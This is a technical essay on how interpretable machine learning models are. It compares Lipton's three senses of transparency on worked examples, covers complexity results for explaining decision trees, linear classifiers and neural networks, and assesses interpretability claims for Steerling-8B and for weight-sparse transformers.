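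Retraining a model can change how people interpret it even when its predictions stay much the same. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, compared many interpretation methods, including decision trees' feature importance scores, on resampled data. The interpretations were often unstable, and less stable than the predictions. More accurate models didn't have more stable interpretations.

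Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, similarly distinguish the stability of a model's structure from the stability of its predictions. Insurers retrain their models often, and experts may lose trust in a model if its interpretation keeps changing.

This could happen in the loan example without any change in the bank's decisions. Suppose the retrained tree tests the home and the other loans first but still computes the same function. The applicant with the input (1, 0, 1, 1) now has a path with two tests instead of four. She might think the bank has stopped considering her job and savings, although they never affected her result. Removing the redundant tests would have given her the same reason both times.

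This doesn't work for everyone. For an applicant who meets all four conditions, the path in the old tree tests only his job and savings, and the path in the new tree tests only his home and lack of other loans. Neither path has a redundant test to remove, so the bank would give him a different reason after retraining, even though each reason was sufficient all along.

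## How the three senses relate to one another

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* arranges the three senses in a hierarchy, in which every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. A deep decision tree that has a readable test at every node but is too large for anyone to take in is at the middle level, decomposable but not simulatable. If this hierarchy were right, showing that a model is simulatable would also show that its parts mean something and that people understand its training.

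The survey describes how models move down the hierarchy as they grow. A linear regression with a few readable features is simulatable. With more features and interactions, people have to study it piece by piece, so it is only decomposable. Once they need mathematical tools to analyse it, it is only algorithmically transparent. The survey describes much the same progression for trees, rule sets, nearest neighbours and additive models. This account is fair when a model grows and nothing else about it changes, but a model's size, the meaning of its parts and the way it was produced can also vary separately.

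### Six test cases

The following table rates six models by Lipton's definitions, with simulatability split into its two subtypes.

| Model | Whole-model simulatability | Single-prediction simulatability | Decomposability | Algorithmic transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-feature lasso with a suppressor | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Decision tree of depth 20 | No | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Ridge regression on a million random features | No | No | No | Yes |
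| Clinical score written by a committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network with three hidden neurons | Yes | Yes | No | In part |
| Additive model with 200 features | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the method |

The lasso is simulatable because a person can take in its five weights and a constant at once, and one prediction needs only five multiplications. It is algorithmically transparent in that training has a unique solution as long as the features come from a continuous distribution. Its decomposability is doubtful. Each weight has a clear role in the calculation, but the suppressor's weight is not the strength of association that Lipton suggests a weight could represent.

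Nobody can take in the whole tree, which has more than a million tests, but a single prediction needs only 20 comparisons, which a person can work through in about three minutes. Each test is a plain statement about one feature, although its effect depends on the tests above it. People understand how greedy training works, but it can miss the best tree.

**Ridge regression.** This is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on the sum of the squared weights. Here each feature is the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the original inputs, such as cos(1.7 × age − 0.4 × blood pressure + 2.9). No person could survey a million of these. The final multiplications for one prediction would take 116 days at ten seconds each. The features have no intuitive meaning, so their weights have none either. But training always has exactly one solution,

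$$w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $I$ is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse exists for any positive $\lambda$, because for any nonzero list of numbers $v$,

$$v^\top(X^\top X+\lambda I)v=\|Xv\|^2+\lambda\|v\|^2>0.$$

This guarantee is stronger than the lasso's, since it holds even if two columns of $X$ are identical.

A model can be simulatable and decomposable without being algorithmically transparent. Suppose a group of doctors agrees to give 2 points for a fever, 1 for a cough and 3 for low blood oxygen. The score is simulatable because anyone can memorise it and add up a patient's points in seconds. It is decomposable because each item is a familiar symptom whose points show how seriously the doctors take it. But it is not algorithmically transparent, because no training algorithm produced it and nobody can prove that another committee with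 the same evidence would choose the same points. The doctors took the place of a training algorithm, and Lipton remarks that human beings have none of the three forms of transparency.

**The small network.** Let $a$ be a patient's age and $b$ her blood pressure, both rescaled, and suppose training has produced

$$h_1=\max(0,\,2a-3b+1),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,-a+2b),\quad h_3=\max(0,\,a+b-1),$$

with the output $2h_1-h_2+3h_3$. The whole model fits on two lines. For $a=b=1$, the neurons give 0, 1 and 1, so the output is 2, and a person can work this out with nine multiplications in a minute and a half. But nobody has a name for "twice the age minus three times the blood pressure plus one, or zero if that is negative". As for training, people understand each step of gradient descent, but the solution is not unique. Listing the three neurons in a different order gives six sets of weights for the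 same function, and training may also stop at a worse function.

A person can't keep all 200 curves of the additive model in mind together, and looking up and adding the 200 scores for one prediction takes about 33 minutes. Each curve, however, shows the effect of one named feature. Fitting smooth curves by penalised least squares usually has a unique solution, but a method that improves one curve at a time and stops early may produce different curves under different settings.

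### Where the hierarchy fails

Both steps of the hierarchy fail under Lipton's definitions, because the small network is simulatable but not decomposable, and the committee's score is decomposable but not algorithmically transparent. The reverse implications also fail. Ridge regression is algorithmically transparent but neither decomposable nor simulatable, and the additive model is decomposable but not simulatable, because nobody can grasp the whole model at once.

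A defender of the survey could reply that it defines the terms differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* describes a simulatable tree as fairly small, with features that are easy to understand. If simulatability requires such features, part of the first implication is true by definition. The survey also takes algorithmic transparency to mean understanding the path from input to output. Anyone who can calculate the committee's score understands that path, so the second implication is easier to defend under this definition.

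These definitions are consistent, but they obscure the cases that Lipton's division can separate. In the survey's summary table, multilayer neural networks fail all three senses, whatever their size. A reader who relied on the table would conclude that nobody can simulate the three-neuron network, even though doing so takes 90 seconds.

For all six models, a person who can take in the whole model can also calculate a single prediction, because none of these models uses any part more than once per prediction. This may not hold for a model that repeats its steps. For example, a recurrent network with ten weights is small enough to memorise, but running it by hand over 10,000 hourly measurements takes 100,000 multiplications, or more than 11 days.

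### Linear models and deep networks

Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks, because the comparison depends on which sense of interpretability is meant. He accepts that linear models are more algorithmically transparent. But a linear model loses simulatability if it has too many features, and decomposability if its features are heavily engineered.

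Lipton adds that developers choosing between linear models and neural networks must often trade algorithmic transparency against decomposability. Linear models often need engineered features to match networks that use raw or lightly processed ones, as in the intensive care study. Networks also learn representations that researchers can visualise or use to find similar cases, which helps with some post-hoc explanations. Linear models have the better track record in studying the natural world, though Lipton knows of no theoretical reason why they must.

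This conclusion is about types of model, so a particular five-feature lasso can still be more interpretable, in all three senses, than a particular network with a billion weights.

Many comparisons still rate model types. In a January 2026 benchmark, Billa and colleagues tested 16 methods on 216 datasets and gave each method one "primary" sense. They classed decision trees and short mathematical formulas as simulatable, linear and additive models as decomposable, and nearest neighbours as algorithmically transparent. Their scheme therefore labels a linear regression with five features "decomposable" and a tree of depth 6, with up to 63 tests, "simulatable".

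The benchmark also includes a lasso on products of up to three features. With 100 original features, there are 176,850 possible terms. The lasso may remove most of them, but the method counts as decomposable however many remain, because Billa and colleagues assigned the three senses by method, not by the size of each trained model. They acknowledge that the extra terms reduce transparency. They use sparsity and tree size as rough stand-ins for interpretability, and report that the optimal-tree method produced sparser trees than the greedy one. They did not try to measure interpretability itself because no objective measure is universally accepted.

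### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

A different way to compare types of model is to ask how much work a computer needs to explain them. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed that one type is more interpretable than another, with respect to a particular question, if the question belongs to an easier complexity class for that type. They considered models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output, and three main questions:

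- What is the smallest number of features that someone must change to flip the output?
- What is the smallest sufficient reason for the output?
- If some features are fixed, how many combinations of the others give the output "yes"? (They call this counting completions.)

Suppose a bank gives 5 points for a job, 3 for savings, 2 for owning a home and 1 for having no other loans, and approves anyone with at least 6. An applicant with a job, savings and no other loans, but no home, has 9 points. If she lost her job, she would have 4 and the bank would refuse her, so the smallest change that reverses the decision is one feature. Her job and savings together are a sufficient reason for approval because they give her 8 points, but her job alone is not because it gives her only 5. For an applicant with a job, 7 of the 8 possible combinations of the other features lead to approval.

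The table gives the results for three types of model. "Easy" means that a computer can answer in polynomial time.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Easy | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Counting completions | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

NP-complete problems have no known fast algorithm. Problems that are $\Sigma_2^p$-complete probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP-complete problem instantly. The class #P covers problems of counting solutions, and researchers believe that its hardest problems are harder still. (The results for trees also cover a more general kind of diagram in which branches can rejoin.)

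The order of trees and linear models reverses between the last two rows. In a linear model, the amount each feature adds doesn't depend on the other features, so a program can find the smallest sufficient reason by adding features in order of how much they support the output, until the remaining features can't change the result. The bank's program would add the job first and then the savings.

A tree has no such ranking. Suppose a different bank approves anyone who has either a guarantor or all three of a job, savings and a home. Its tree tests for the job, savings, home and guarantor, in that order. An applicant with all four reaches "approve" after the first three tests, and none of the three is redundant. But having a guarantor is a sufficient reason by itself, and her path never tests for it. The method in the previous section only removes tests from the path, so it would miss this shorter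 reason. A program may have to search a very large number of combinations of features to be sure of finding the shortest reason.

Counting the inputs that receive a given prediction is easier for a tree than for a linear model, because every input ends at exactly one leaf. In the four-feature loan tree from the previous section, a leaf after two tests covers 4 of the 16 possible inputs, a leaf after three covers 2 and a leaf after four covers 1. The three leaves that predict "approve" cover 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 inputs. For a linear model, a program has to count the combinations of weights that reach the threshold, and with 100 features there are about $10^{30}$ combinations in total.

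That difficulty disappears if the weights are small whole numbers. A program can go through the features one at a time and record how many combinations lead to each total. With 100 features worth at most 5 points each, it tracks at most 501 totals. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting is easy with such weights, and that a program can efficiently approximate the count for other linear models. Under standard assumptions, neither result carries over to neural networks. Linear models therefore have an advantage over networks in counting too, even though the two share an entry in the table.

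The complexity classes in the table don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with few layers. Using a finer classification, the researchers showed that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, provided a standard kind of conjecture is true and the weights don't have too many digits.

These results describe how the work grows in the worst case. With ten features, a computer can answer all three questions for any model by trying the 1,024 possible inputs. An "easy" question may still be far too much work for a person, because the time depends on the size of the model. A program can count completions for the tree of depth 20 by visiting its million leaves, which would take a person months. The measure therefore reflects how well a computer can explain a type of model afterwards, which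 differs from all three of Lipton's senses. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have the definitive notion of interpretability, and they point out that the ranking depends on the questions chosen.

### Questions about one prediction and about all of them

The ranking of trees and linear models reverses again when the question is about the whole model. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines a global sufficient reason as a set of features whose values determine the prediction for every input. A bank could use one to find which questions it can drop from its application form without changing any decision.

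| Type of model | Smallest sufficient reason for one prediction | Smallest global sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | NP-complete | Easy |
| Linear classifiers | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Neural networks | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | coNP-complete |

(A coNP-complete problem is as hard as an NP-complete one, with the roles of "yes" and "no" reversed.)

Bassan and colleagues prove that every model has only one global sufficient reason from which nothing can be removed. It contains exactly the features that affect the prediction for at least one input. A single prediction, by contrast, can have many such reasons. If a model outputs "yes" whenever at least 10 of 20 features are present, then for an input with all 20, any 10 of them form a sufficient reason, and there are 184,756 ways to choose them.

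A program can find the global reason for a tree by comparing pairs of leaves with different predictions, but for a linear model, even deciding whether one feature ever matters can be hard. Suppose a bank gives 6 points for a job, 10 for savings, 14 for a home and 1 for a phone contract, and approves anyone with at least 16. The phone contract could matter only to someone with exactly 15 points from the other features. Those points are all even, so nobody can have 15 and the phone contract never affects a decision. If the threshold were 15, the phone contract would decide the outcome for an applicant whose only other points came from a home. With many large weights, checking whether some combination adds up to an exact total is a well-known hard problem called subset sum.

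This example is also relevant to decomposability. A phone contract helps no applicant, although its weight of 1 has a clear role in the sum and a reader would naturally assume that the contract helps some.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) extends the comparison to reasons that make a prediction likely rather than certain. For trees, finding such a reason for one prediction is NP-hard even if it doesn't have to be the shortest, while the global version is easy. The local version is harder because adding a fact to a reason can weaken it, so a program that removes facts one at a time can stop too early. In the four-feature loan tree, if all combinations are equally common, 62.5% of people with a job get approved, but only 25% of people with a job and no savings do.

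Combining models changes the comparison again. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that even two linear models that vote together are hard to explain, while several kinds of explanation remain easy for a small number of trees. Suppose one linear model votes "yes" when the total is at least 15 and another when it is at most 15. Both vote "yes" only when the total is exactly 15, so finding an input that makes them do so is the subset-sum problem again. By contrast, a program can merge three trees with 100 leaves each into a single tree with at most a million leaves.

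Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found that an additive model's place in these rankings depends on the values that each feature can take. If every feature has a short list of possible values, a program can look up the highest and lowest score on each curve and use them to quickly find the smallest change or the smallest sufficient reason. The additive model with 200 features would be easy to explain in this way if its curves were short tables of scores. If the features are continuous and each curve is a neural network, finding the highest and lowest scores can be hard, and finding the smallest change becomes NP-complete.

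The difficulty of calculating an explanation can also depend on the form of the model's output. Bassan and colleagues show that, for features with a short list of possible values, Shapley values are easy to calculate when an additive model predicts a number, such as a house price, but #P-complete to calculate when the model turns the same sum into a yes-or-no decision.

### Creel's three kinds of transparency

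Lipton's senses describe the model and its training, but a user often depends on a computer program that is supposed to implement the model. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency that take the program into account. Functional transparency is knowledge of the program's algorithm. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

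The scoring system for sleep apnea shows why the difference matters. A man of 50 with normal blood pressure and a body mass index of exactly 30 gets 2 points and screens positive. If a programmer wrote "greater than 30" instead of "at least 30", the software would give him 0 points and a negative result. The printed score is still simulatable, but a doctor who has only that lacks structural transparency. If the code is right but a nurse left the body mass index blank and the software stored a zero, the doctor needs run transparency to find the mistake. Working through the score herself helps her notice that something is wrong, because she can compare her total with the software's.

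Decomposability has no close counterpart in Creel's scheme. For the ridge regression on random features, someone could know the algorithm, the code and every detail of a run without knowing what any of the million features means.

Her categories also apply to the program that trains a model. Students who write the training code for a neural network know which algorithm the code follows, so they have functional transparency. Lipton's algorithmic transparency requires more, such as a proof that training reaches a unique solution. An auditor who wants to repeat the training also needs run transparency, to learn the random starting values.

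### Are the concepts too vague to use?

Another philosopher, Maya Krishnan, doubts that such concepts are useful. In *Against Interpretability*, also from 2020, she argues that "interpretability" and related terms are too ill-defined to serve the purposes people use them for. People want interpretable models to achieve other goals, such as knowing whether an algorithm is reliable or discriminatory, and she thinks they can often pursue those goals directly.

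The table of six models gives her argument some support. Under a law that required banks to use "interpretable" models, a bank could not tell whether an additive model with 200 features complied. The complexity results make a single ranking even harder to justify, because the order of trees and linear models depends on the question, even when the question is mathematically precise.

One reply is to choose the sense that fits a stated purpose. Creel recommends seeking whichever kind of transparency is most useful for the task. An attorney checking her client's risk score needs single-prediction simulatability. A hospital committee reviewing every rule before approving a model needs whole-model simulatability. Doctors looking for misleading patterns need decomposability, and a bank that retrains its model every month can use algorithmic transparency.

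Part of Krishnan's argument still holds under this reply, because once someone has stated the purpose and the property, the word "interpretable" adds little. The reply also doesn't settle whether the purpose requires transparency. In the earlier example of a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, an auditor who read the weight on sex might have suspected discrimination. She could have learned more by comparing the model's average output for men and women, without looking at the weights.

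The pneumonia model is a harder case for Krishnan's argument. Further tests on patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the low risk for patients with asthma, but researchers noticed the danger by reading the model.

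## Formal definitions, and the label applied to language models

Krishnan's objection would be weaker if someone could define interpretability mathematically. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues try to do so in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025). They cite a 2023 textbook in which Kevin Murphy claims that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. They think researchers can't work out how to design interpretable models without a usable definition.

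### Two routes to the same answer

Their definition compares two ways of getting an answer. A user can run the model and translate its output into her own terms, or she can translate the input and work out the answer herself. If $m$ is the model, $h$ is the user's reasoning and $\tau$ is the translation, the model is interpretable to her when

$$\tau(m(x))=h(\tau(x))\quad\text{for every input } x.$$

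Barbiero and colleagues call this property inference equivariance. In their example, a model takes two numbers describing a picture of a 0 or a 1 and outputs a third number. The user translates $x_1=1$ as "it is a one", $x_2=1$ as "it is red" and an output of 1 as "it is even".

| Picture | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Model's output | User's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | even |
| 0 in another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 | even |
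| 1 in another colour | 1 | 0 | 0 | not even |

For the second picture, the model outputs 1, which the user translates as "even". If she instead translates the input, she gets "not a one and not red", concludes that the digit is 0 and answers "even" herself. The two routes also agree for the other two pictures.

The table leaves out the fourth possible input, a red 1. If the model output 1, meaning "even", for that picture, the user would disagree, although the first three checks had succeeded. The translation would also fail if the user read both $x_1=0$ and $x_1=1$ as "it is a one", because she couldn't tell the last two pictures in the table apart and would have to give them the same answer.

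Checking every input quickly becomes impossible, because $D$ yes-or-no features have $2^D$ combinations. A picture with 100 black-or-white pixels has about $1.3\times10^{30}$ possible versions. At a billion checks per second, a computer would need about 40 trillion years. (Barbiero and colleagues say that this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The usual estimate is about $10^{80}$, so the picture would have to be 17 pixels by 17.)

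They reduce the work by using concepts, meaningful properties such as "red" that a model computes on the way to its answer. If the answer depends on the picture only through ten yes-or-no concepts, the user has to check at most 1,024 combinations. She needs fewer checks if the model combines the concepts in small, meaningful steps. Nine steps with two inputs each can combine ten concepts, and each step has four cases, so 36 checks are enough.

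These counts hold only if the model and the user mean the same thing by each concept. Barbiero and colleagues call a translation sound if a statement and its translation are true of the same objects. But the user would have to go through every possible picture again to be certain that the model's "red" covers exactly the pictures she would call red. Concepts therefore make the model's last step easier to check, but researchers can still test the step from pixels to concepts only on a sample.

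A model can also give correct answers when its concepts are mislabelled. Suppose its "one" detector responds to zeros, its "zero" detector responds to ones, and it outputs "even" whenever "one" is active. All its outputs are correct, and a translation that swaps the two names makes the routes agree. But a user who trusted the labels would think the model classifies 1 as even.

### What the definition rules out

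Barbiero and colleagues admit that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation. If the user is an exact copy of the model and the translation leaves everything unchanged, then $h=m$, and both routes give $m(x)$ for every input. A network with a billion weights is therefore interpretable to another computer running the same network.

The translation could also turn each picture into the model's answer for that picture, so that the user would only have to repeat the answer. Requiring a sound translation prevents this, because "this pixel is black" and "this number is even" are not true of the same pictures. But the requirement doesn't exclude the copy of the model, whose translation is sound because it changes nothing.

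Without a limit on the user, then, the definition excludes nothing. If the user is a particular person with an hour to spare, it excludes a great deal, but only because of the time limit, which plays the same role as "reasonable time" in Lipton's definition. Barbiero and colleagues say they have formalised an earlier idea of Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), who called a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. The equation requires correct predictions but has no term for efficiency.

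The equation also concerns only inputs and outputs. A huge network that had learned to add two numbers would satisfy it for anyone who can add, even someone with no idea how the network works. In an appendix, Barbiero and colleagues extend the requirement to parameters, so that the two routes must still agree after someone changes a parameter. The toy house-price model meets this stricter requirement. If the weight for floor area rises from 2,000 to 2,100, anyone can work out that the predicted price of a 100-square-metre house rises by 10,000. Few people could predict the effect of changing one weight in the adding network.

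They also allow for partial interpretability, where the routes agree for some inputs but not others. As in the simulation experiments, though, a user who always gives the most common answer can often agree with a model without understanding it.

### A user with limits

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) build limits on the user into the theory. Their "bounded formal user" has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of scoring how well each concept fits an object, and limited time or computing power. This user might score an apple 0.9 for "round" and 0.3 for "small", then multiply the two to get 0.27 for "small and round".

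A model is interpretable to this user if it satisfies three premises:

- It agrees with her about what each concept means.
- Once the concepts are fixed, nothing else can change its output.
- It combines concepts only in ways that she can follow, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

The researchers turn each premise into a statement about what happens when an object changes. Under the first premise, any change that raises the user's score for a concept must also raise the model's score. If enlarging a picture of an apple raises the user's score for "size" from 1.3 to 1.5 and the model's from 40 to 52, the two agree, because only the direction of the change matters. Under the second premise, if the model calls the picture an apple because it is small and round, changing the background must not affect the answer.

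The third premise excludes a user who is a copy of a huge network, because she would not count as bounded. This premise is close to simulatability, though it covers only how the model combines its concepts, not how it computes them from pixels. The first premise is close to decomposability, and none of the three concerns training.

Neither paper refutes Murphy's claim. Barbiero and colleagues say that their 2025 definition is general but not universal. The 2026 theory lets its users choose the premises, which the paper compares to choosing different axioms in geometry. One hospital might accept rules with five conditions and another rules with fifty, so the same model could satisfy only one hospital's definition. People must make such a choice themselves before the theory can help them turn it into precise tests.

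### Five conditions for a language model

A user working within any realistic limit could not simulate a large language model, because predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) can take billions of multiplications.

Researchers who call such models interpretable must therefore mean something else. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, call a method intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the path of the computation, so that changing one directly changes the output. This excludes tools that describe a finished model from outside. But every neuron in an ordinary network also lies on that path, so the criterion depends mostly on what counts as "interpretable".

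Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give a more detailed definition. They work at Guide Labs and built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Their definition depends on five choices:

- an attribution, which divides responsibility for an output among certain variables;
- a family of interventions, such as hiding a word or changing a variable;
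- a semantic map, which gives each variable a description in words;
- a tolerance $\xi$;
- a coverage threshold $\zeta$.

A model is inherently interpretable with respect to these choices if its training or fine-tuning procedure produces models that meet five conditions:

1. Nativeness: the attributed variables are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the attribution predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. If $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in a token's score and $\hat\Delta\ell$ is the change that the attribution implies, then $|\Delta\ell-\hat\Delta\ell|\le\xi$.
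3. Validity: training has prepared the model for the interventions, for example by including texts with hidden words.
4. Interpretation: each description accurately states what its variable encodes.
5. Coverage: the variables together account for at least a fraction $\zeta$ of the prediction, and the attribution lists the remainder separately.

Madsen and colleagues add that this is a guarantee about specified questions, and that they don't claim people can understand the entire model.

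An ordinary language model comes close to meeting this definition. Its last layer produces a list of numbers $h_1,\dots,h_d$, and the score of a token $y$ is a weighted sum of them:

$$\ell_y=h_1W_{y,1}+\dots+h_dW_{y,d}.$$

Suppose the attribution credits each number with its own term in this sum. The numbers are part of the computation, and changing one changes the score by exactly the amount the attribution implies, so agreement holds with $\xi=0$. Madsen and colleagues count an edit to a concept as valid if it stays within the range of values already observed, and edits to these numbers could meet the same standard. Coverage is 100%. Only the fourth condition fails, because nobody can accurately describe what most of the numbers encode. Whether a model deserves the label therefore depends largely on the evidence that its variables are described accurately.

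### How Steerling-8B works

Steerling-8B has a concept module between its last layer and its output. The module splits the list $h$ into a part made of known concepts, a part made of unknown concepts and a residual $\varepsilon$, so that a token's score is

$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y)+\varepsilon\cdot W_y.$$

Here $k_i$ measures how active known concept $i$ is, from 0 to 1, $K_i$ is the list of numbers that represents that concept in the network, and $W_y$ is the list that represents the token. $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the corresponding values for the unknown concepts. The known concepts number about 33,700, and Guide Labs used language models to produce their names and descriptions before training. There are three times as many unknown concepts, which the network forms during training and which have no names.

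In an invented example, the score for the token "goal" gets 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 from the concept "football" and 0.1 × (−1.0) = −0.1 from "law". If the unknown concepts add 0.8 and the residual adds 0.3, the score is 2.8. Setting "football" to zero and keeping everything else fixed lowers the score by exactly 1.8. Madsen and colleagues therefore say a design like this gives exact agreement, with $\xi=0$.

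The three parts always add up to $h$ because the residual is defined as whatever remains after subtracting the concepts. This would be true even if all the concepts were random. Madsen and colleagues recognise that the residual could account for most of $h$, leaving the decomposition "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". They try to prevent this by randomly switching off the residual during training and by training the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever the known ones leave out.

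The exact result also applies only to changes made in the module. Madsen and colleagues measure the influence of words in the prompt by estimating how a token's score changes as each word goes from hidden to visible. Steerling-8B learned to write by filling in hidden tokens, so it has seen many incomplete texts and the comparison meets the validity condition. But the whole network lies between the prompt and the score, so simple addition can't guarantee agreement for prompt words.

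### Coverage and meaning

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage as the share of a token's score that comes from known and unknown concepts, counting every contribution as positive. This share averaged 87.6% in the base model and 89.3% after they trained it to follow instructions. In the "goal" example, the known concepts contribute 1.7 in total, the unknown ones 0.8 and the residual 0.3, so the share is 2.5/2.8, or 89%.

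The share would also be 89% if the known concepts contributed 0.1 and the unknown ones 2.4. A high share therefore doesn't show that the concepts with descriptions account for most of the prediction. Large contributions can also cancel out. If the known concepts add 5, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the share is 91%, even though the final score equals the residual's contribution.

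For the fourth condition, Madsen and colleagues tested whether people recognise the known concepts. They gave nine people lists of words that were unusually common in texts tagged with a concept, covering 100 concepts. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and that they were incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The names in the library averaged 3.98, names that other people had written averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

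This is good evidence that the names suit the tagged texts, at least for the concepts tested. But the study tested the library, not the variables inside Steerling-8B. To test the variables, the researchers took the tokens that each concept's list of numbers promotes most and had a language model rate how well they matched the concept's name and description. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

A variable could do well on that test and still encode more than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also carries information about gender. The attribution would correctly predict what happens when someone changes the variable, but the description would be incomplete. An auditor looking for gender bias might see only "sports" in the list of concepts and conclude that gender played no part. As with the suppressor's weight in the linear model, knowing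 the variable's role in the calculation would not be enough to tell what it means.

### Steering

If the concepts are named accurately, activating one should produce text about it. Madsen and colleagues tested this by "steering" the network, adding a concept's list of numbers to its internal state while it wrote. A language model rated the texts from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. The last column combines the two averages, penalising a low value on either.

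| Version and method | Concept present | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main training, concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After main training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering introduced the concept more strongly than naming it in the prompt, but produced worse text. It often had no effect on less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The researchers attributed this to the absence of such changes in the model's training, which is a failure of their validity condition. Adding short phases of training with steering improved the scores, but the final combined score was still about the same as the earlier version's score with a prompt.

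### Scale and cost

Madsen and colleagues also asked whether larger models become harder to interpret. They trained smaller models with and without the concept module, varying the amount of computation by a factor of about a thousand. All four of their measures, including coverage and the match between tokens and names, improved with more computation. From the smaller models they predicted a coverage of 0.915 and a match of 3.87 for Steerling-8B, close to the actual 0.876 and 3.77. The module's share of the parameters also falls as models grow, from about 89% at a size of 10 million to 4% at 8 billion.

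The effect on accuracy is harder to judge. Barbiero and colleagues report that language models built on their 2026 theory match equivalent opaque ones, and conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from poor design. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, against an average of 57.8% for six open models of similar size. Those models had used between 2 and 16 times as much computation, which could explain the gap. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B scored 33.6% on six tests and five other models averaged 45.4%. The smaller models give a fairer comparison, because each pair differed mainly in the module. Madsen and colleagues found that adding the module to these models caused only a small, fixed change in how performance improved with computation.

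They claim one of Lipton's three senses, decomposability, in a limited form that applies to the attributed variables but not to the layers that compute them. They show that the contributions add up exactly. They also give partial evidence that the named concepts mean what their descriptions say, though three quarters of the concepts have no description.

They give up both kinds of simulatability. In the final model, at most 160 concepts contribute to a prediction, so a person who spent ten seconds on each could add up one token's score in about 27 minutes. But she would have to get each concept's activation from the network, and even then she would need about five years to confirm that no other token in the vocabulary of 100,281 had a higher score.

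The model also lacks algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense. The researchers used smaller models to predict its final loss fairly well; they predicted 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. But they also chose a schedule for hiding tokens that had looked slightly better in small trials, and at full scale it hid so much text that the model lost about a quarter of its best score on a test of general knowledge. They identified the cause only after the run had finished.

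### Transformers with few connections

Steerling-8B's concepts come at the end of the network and leave the earlier layers unchanged. Researchers at OpenAI have instead tried to make the inside of a language model readable. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes its function easier to identify.

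The OpenAI team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level, and replaced each removed part's activity with its average. They call the remaining parts the circuit for that task. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with a similar overall loss.

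One task is to close quoted text in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In the circuit for this task, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that copies information between positions in a text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end. The model then outputs the matching mark.

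Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a longer text would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. They tested the model on longer texts, and it made those mistakes. This resembles the agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues, because people used their understanding of the model to predict the effect of a change before making it.

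This is again a claim of decomposability, because the parts of the circuits often correspond to natural concepts. The circuit for quotation marks is strong evidence, since both neurons and the connection between them have a clear meaning. Circuit size is weaker evidence, because a small circuit can have parts that nobody can interpret. A person can also work through the choice of a quotation mark by hand. This is a form of single-prediction simulatability, but it holds only for that task and only after a program has removed the rest of the network. Because the removal is a separate step after training, the circuits are partly a post-hoc explanation of a model designed to make such explanations easier.

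The researchers give up whole-model simulatability. At ten seconds per weight, a person would need more than three years to read even 10 million nonzero weights. The researchers don't claim algorithmic transparency either. Their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger models offered a better balance between ability and circuit size, but the team had not found a way to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

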